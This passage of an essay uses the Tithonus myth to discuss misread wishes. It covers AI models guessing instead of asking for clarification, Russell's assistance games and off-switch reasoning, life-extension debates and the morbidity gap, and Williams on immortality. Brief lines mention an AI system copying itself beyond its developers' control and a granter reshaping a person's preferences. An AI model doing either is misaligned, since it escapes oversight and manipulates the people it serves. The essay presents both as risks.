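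Ignorance of a gap does not explain all the guessing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answer the same kind of question directly in ordinary use. This resembles Tennyson's careless giver more than the Outcome Pump, though a trained habit of answering would explain it without any attitude towards the user. None of these experiments tested whether models exploit a gap as Apollo did.

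People also guess what ambiguous wording means. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared models with humans working together on a task and found that the humans rarely asked for clarification, preferring to act on an assumption. The models sometimes asked where the humans had not.

Training can change the habit. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that a model merely instructed to ask either questions every request or asks something too vague to recover the missing information. A model trained for software work in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions.

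### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell would make asking part of the machine's purpose. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He proposes instead that the machine pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. The formal version is an *assistance game* with two players, a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises these probabilities as it observes the human's choices, commands and inaction.

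A robot like this has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it proposes the action first, and she knows which case is true and can switch the robot off, the bad case becomes 0 and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6.

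The whole gain of 4 comes from her knowledge. If she would approve the action in either case, the average falls back to 2 and the robot gains nothing by consulting her. If Zeus had only asked Eos whether she really wanted Tithonus to be immortal, she would have said yes, and her answer would not have helped. If he had asked whether Tithonus should stay young, she would have given the right answer at once, but to ask that, Zeus had to suspect that youth might matter. So asking reduces the need for the background knowledge that Summers-Stay describes but does not remove it. A granter still has to know enough to raise the possibility, but need not be sure of the answer.

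While Tithonus was still young, Eos would be equally content whether or not she cared about youth, so her happiness in those years was no evidence either way. A machine that began 90% sure that she cared should still be 90% sure decades later, and it should ask her before his hair turns grey. If it instead took her contentment as approval of everything about the gift, it would become more confident each year that nothing was missing.

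Another difficulty, which Russell lists among the open problems, is that people's preferences change with experience, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the person who made the request or the person she later becomes. A machine might also shape those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, a granter judged only by Eos's contentment could let Tithonus age and change her preferences so that she liked his grey hair.

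### Gifts that cannot be recalled

Correction works for Midas because the harm appears quickly, he recognises it, and the god is able and willing to remove it. By the time Eos had reason to complain, Tithonus had already lost part of what she valued.

Current agents also tend to raise their doubts late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked on incomplete office tasks in 100 sessions and could ask a user for help at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. Asking late may be harmless if the agent is drafting a document, but if it has already deleted files or sent messages, the answer may come too late. Byrnes makes the same point about larger actions, such as an AI system copying itself to computers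 outside its developers' control. A reward function that would penalise the copying can correct the system only after the copying has happened.

Zeus's gifts are irreversible. In the first book of the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis asks him to help the Trojans until the Greeks honour her son Achilles. He tells her that he can never take back anything he confirms by bowing his head, and that it will neither prove false nor go unfulfilled. In the Hymn he bows his head to Eos too. A granter who cannot reverse a gift has more reason to ask questions before giving it than one who can.

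Still, even if Zeus could not revoke his gift of immortality, he could have added youth to it, which was what Eos needed. Ovid imagines her trying to get this in book 9 of the *Metamorphoses*. After Hebe, the goddess of youth, makes the hero Iolaus young again, the other gods demand the same for their favourites, and the dawn goddess complains that her husband is old. Jupiter, the Roman Zeus, refuses them all. He says that fate gave Iolaus back his youth, and that fate rules Jupiter too. If he could change it, he says, his own son Aeacus would not be bent with age.

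## The view that endless life was the wrong thing to ask for

Tennyson's Tithonus asks why a man should want to differ from "the kindly race of men" or to go beyond "the goal of ordinance". "Kindly" here has its old sense of "natural", and the goal of ordinance is the appointed limit of human life. If nobody should want to pass that limit, Eos's request would have been a mistake even if she had also asked for youth and the granter had understood her perfectly.

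Tithonus's story is weak evidence for this view, because he has been decrepit for a very long time when he asks the question, and ageing alone could explain his despair. The goddess beside him is immortal and young, and she does not ask to die. Debates about ageing research are mostly about whether a longer life would bring a longer decline. Philosophers have asked whether an endless life without any decline would be worth having.

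### The global nursing home

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has long argued that longer lives are likely to mean more years of frailty. In a debate with Ronald Bailey of the magazine *Reason*, transcribed in SAGE Crossroads' *What are the Possibilities and the Pitfalls in Aging Research* (2003), he said that medicine advances unevenly. It has saved people from so many illnesses that large numbers now live long enough to develop Alzheimer's disease, and he could imagine a future in which people wanted to die but couldn't. He did not call for limits on the research, and he accepted that everybody would like a longer and healthier life.

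Fukuyama explains in his essay *Against Life Extension* that sight, hearing, strength, immunity and thought each deteriorate on their own schedule. He thinks medicine is unlikely to keep them all going and let them fail together. Suppose a person depends on ten such faculties and medicine has a 90% chance of preserving each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of preserving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

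Bailey's answer, in effect, is that the outcomes are not independent. In Reason (2003) he proposed treating ageing itself, not only the diseases that come with it, so that people would be "younger longer" instead of older longer. If many faculties fail because of the same underlying process, one treatment could protect many of them.

Aubrey de Grey, a researcher and campaigner on ageing, named Fukuyama's worry after the myth. In his editorial *Combating the Tithonus Error* (2008), he defined the error as the conviction that successful work against ageing would produce "a global nursing home", a phrase he credits to Fukuyama's 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*. The editorial opens with Tennyson's lines, which question the wish for a longer life as such, but de Grey mainly answers the fear of frailty.

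He argues that because frailty is dangerous, a treatment that left people frail would not keep them alive for long, so the easiest way to lengthen life is to lengthen its healthy part. He adds that in every laboratory experiment that substantially increased lifespan, the frail period at the end grew no longer. He expects human decline to come later and last about as long as it does now. He also rejects the hope of shortening the decline without extending life, since whatever postpones illness should postpone death too.

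De Grey thought promises would persuade nobody, because the public knows that scientists often create things they did not intend to, so he preferred a demonstration. The Methuselah Foundation, where he worked, offered a prize for extending the lifespan of mice. The prize was deliberately underspecified, and its rules did not mention health. De Grey was betting that researchers who pursued lifespan alone would end up with healthy mice anyway.

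The bet relies on a link between health and survival, which Zeus broke by keeping Tithonus alive however weak he became. No doctor can do that completely, but hospitals and nursing homes can keep very frail people alive for years, and laboratory mice get no comparable care. De Grey's argument therefore depends on how a treatment works. If it slows or repairs ageing throughout the body, health and survival should rise together. If it mainly stops frail people from dying, or rejuvenates the heart while the brain declines, Fukuyama's fear could come true. The editorial asserts the laboratory result without reviewing the experiments, and results in mice would not settle what happens to people with access to intensive care.

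### Have longer lives been healthier?

Researchers proposed three rival forecasts in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Gruenberg warned that people saved from death would spend more years ill. Fries predicted a *compression of morbidity*, in which prevention would delay disability more than it delayed death, shortening the period of disability late in life. Manton expected chronic illness to become more common but less disabling.

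In *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap*, Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested Fries's forecast with estimates for 204 countries and territories. They subtracted healthy life expectancy from life expectancy and called the difference the morbidity gap. Healthy life expectancy counts a year with an illness as less than a full year, and deducts more for more disabling conditions. For example, ten years with a condition weighted at 0.1 would add one year to the gap.

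The global gap grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, and the central estimate rose in every country or territory except Palestine. Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, found the same trend in the WHO's own data, where the gap grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. The table divides the gains in life expectancy into healthy years and the rest.

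| Population | Period | Gain in life expectancy (years) | Gain in healthy life expectancy (years) | Healthy share of the gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1990–2023 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 78% | Hay and colleagues |
| World | 2000–2019 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 83% | Garmany and Terzic |
| US men | 2000–2019 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 27% | Garmany and Terzic |
| US women | 2000–2019 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0% | Garmany and Terzic |

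Worldwide, about four-fifths of the time added to people's lives was healthy, which is far from the fate of Tithonus. American women come closest to his fate, gaining a year and a half of life but no additional healthy time.

Whether illness has been compressed also depends on the measure. Someone who lives to 80 with 11 years of poor health has more years of it than someone who lives to 70 with 10, but those years are a smaller share of the longer life. Fries's forecast was about the number of years, and later researchers reinterpreted it as being about the share. Globally, both the number and the share rose, the share from 13.6% to 14.5%, but Hay and colleagues found that the share fell in about 15% of countries.

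They attribute part of the growing gap to treatments that prevent deaths from a disease without preventing the disease itself. People who would have died live on with it, and they live long enough to develop other conditions that disable without killing. The largest contributors to the gap in 2023 were disorders of the muscles and bones, especially low back pain, at 1.8 years, and mental disorders, at 1.6 years. Many of these conditions begin well before old age, and the gap widened throughout adult life.

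So survival is a useful but incomplete target. A health service judged by life expectancy alone would have counted those extra years for American women as a success. We cannot tell from these figures what would happen if a country pursued only survival, because health services in these decades also treated pain, depression and deafness. The size of the global gap is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 11.2 years in 1990 and 8.2 to 13.7 in 2023, although the interval for the increase, 1.3 to 2.6 years, is well above zero. Better diagnosis may account for some of the rise. Both studies also use survey-based weights for how disabling each condition is, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

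The figures are even weaker evidence about treatments for ageing itself, since past gains came mostly from sanitation, antibiotics and the treatment of particular diseases. Fight Aging!'s *Quantifying the Distance in Years Between Healthspan and Lifespan* makes this point in reply to the 2024 figures and predicts that therapies that repair the damage of ageing would extend healthy life instead. Han and de Magalhães (2026) write in *The ethics case for longevity science* that recent research shows that ageing is malleable. That makes de Grey's forecast more plausible, but it doesn't establish that a treatment for people would preserve all their faculties together. The record so far fits Fukuyama's description of uneven progress, but it is also consistent with de Grey's prediction, which concerns a kind of treatment that has contributed little or nothing to these figures.

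### A badly worded wish and a bad aim

A wish can fail because its wording misses what the wisher wanted, or because getting what she wanted would not be good for her. We can tell which has happened by imagining that the granter delivers exactly what she had in mind. If that would have been good for her, the fault lay in the wording or in how the granter carried it out.

By this test, the global nursing home is a failure to meet the aim, because the people who want longer lives want healthy ones, and Fukuyama doubts that medicine will provide them. The remedies for that kind of failure are a fuller request or a better granter, but neither helps when the aim itself is bad. A granter who understood the wisher perfectly and did as she intended would still give her something she would be better off without.

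Fukuyama has another objection, which would apply even if treatment worked perfectly. He thinks that people's outlooks become fixed early in life, so society adapts as one generation replaces another, and that longer lives would slow this down. Bailey replied that newcomers already work around the old, as Bill Gates did when he started his own company instead of working his way up at IBM. Whoever is right, the objection concerns harm to other people and leaves open whether endless youth would be good for the person who had it. In the Hymn, that person would be Tithonus, for whom Eos makes the wish.

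### Williams and the woman who stopped ageing

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that endless life would be undesirable even with lasting youth. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek that Janáček made into an opera. In the play, a physician at a sixteenth-century court tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. It stops her ageing for three hundred years at a time. Williams described her as having been 42 for three centuries, though she is somewhat younger in the play. She has the youth that Eos forgot to ask for, but she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She finds that singing and silence are the same in the end, and refuses another dose.

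*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) reconstructs Williams's argument. Some desires are *conditional* on staying alive. A person may want food or pain relief for as long as she lives and still not care whether she goes on living. A *categorical* desire, which might be a wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives her a reason to go on living. Williams thought that a person with a definite character can find only a limited range of things meaningful, and that, given enough time, she would do them all and run out of categorical desires.

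She might develop new desires by becoming a different sort of person. But Williams held that her categorical desires are part of what makes her the same person over time, so if they were all replaced, it is doubtful that she would be the one enjoying the new life. Adding a clause against boredom would therefore not fix the wish, because the granter would have to either keep her character, which will run out of interests, or replace it. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that staying the same person requires such stable desires.

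John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin also doubt that the desires would run out. Fischer had earlier distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves after one or a few experiences from *repeatable* ones such as good food, music and sex. People do not tire of repeatable pleasures for good if they space them out. The philosopher Corliss Lamont said he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. Outward-looking projects can also keep providing new things to do, since new diseases appear while researchers cure old ones, and writers produce novels faster than anyone could read them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that pessimists picture life as a library with a fixed number of books.

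The philosopher Shelly Kagan anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that there would always be paintings one had not seen, but that after enough of them, the rest would no longer be new in a way that could engage anyone. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people get more than information from a painting or a friendship, and that the experience need not wear out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds that people might eventually forget having satisfied a desire and so could satisfy it again.

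In *Life Is Good*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer grants for the sake of argument that all projects would end. He would still choose to live, much as a bored passenger on a long flight does crosswords and looks forward to the meal without hoping the plane will explode. But he accepts that life would not be worth choosing if boredom were so deep that nothing could give pleasure.

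Fischer's examples seriously weaken the claim that everyone must end up like Elina. They do less to show that a given person would not, since nobody has observed a life of even two centuries, and one fictional singer is no better evidence than a man who enjoys water at sixty-two. The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker conclusion than Williams's, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

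### A gift without an exit

How bad that bet is depends on whether the immortal can choose to die. In a thought experiment Fischer borrows from Thomas Nagel, someone in good health chooses every Monday between another week of life and a painless death. Fischer would choose the week every time, and he calls this equivalent to choosing to live for ever. But only the weekly choice lets him change his mind, even though the two may produce the same life.

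Suppose that in every century an ageless person has a 1% chance of falling into a joyless boredom that never lifts. The chance of avoiding it is about 37% over a hundred centuries, about 0.004% over a thousand, and zero over an endless life. A person who can choose to die loses little by trying such a life, but one who cannot will almost certainly spend an infinite time in misery after a finite time of pleasure. If the risk instead halves every century, the chance of ever falling into this boredom stays below 2%. Williams, the pessimist, and Fischer, the optimist, disagree partly about whether the risk would fall quickly enough to keep the total chance low.

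Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin mostly defend *medical immortality*, their term for freedom from ageing and disease. A medically immortal person can still die in an accident, on one estimate after 5,775 years on average. Philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum and Todd May suggest that love and work would lose their intensity if there were always more time. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that time would still matter because death would still be possible. They think the problem of lost urgency would arise only with *true immortality*, in which nothing can kill a person.

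Tithonus seems to have true immortality. In Tennyson's poem the Hours wear him down but cannot kill him, and he would still be unable to die if the wish had included youth. It would have been safer to ask for youth and life for as long as he wanted them. Elina has something close to that choice, because she can decline the next dose, and Tithonus is pleading for it when he asks the goddess to take back her gift. Eos might not have wanted to give it to him, because she asked for a lover she would never lose, and a Tithonus who was free to give up his immortality could have left her.
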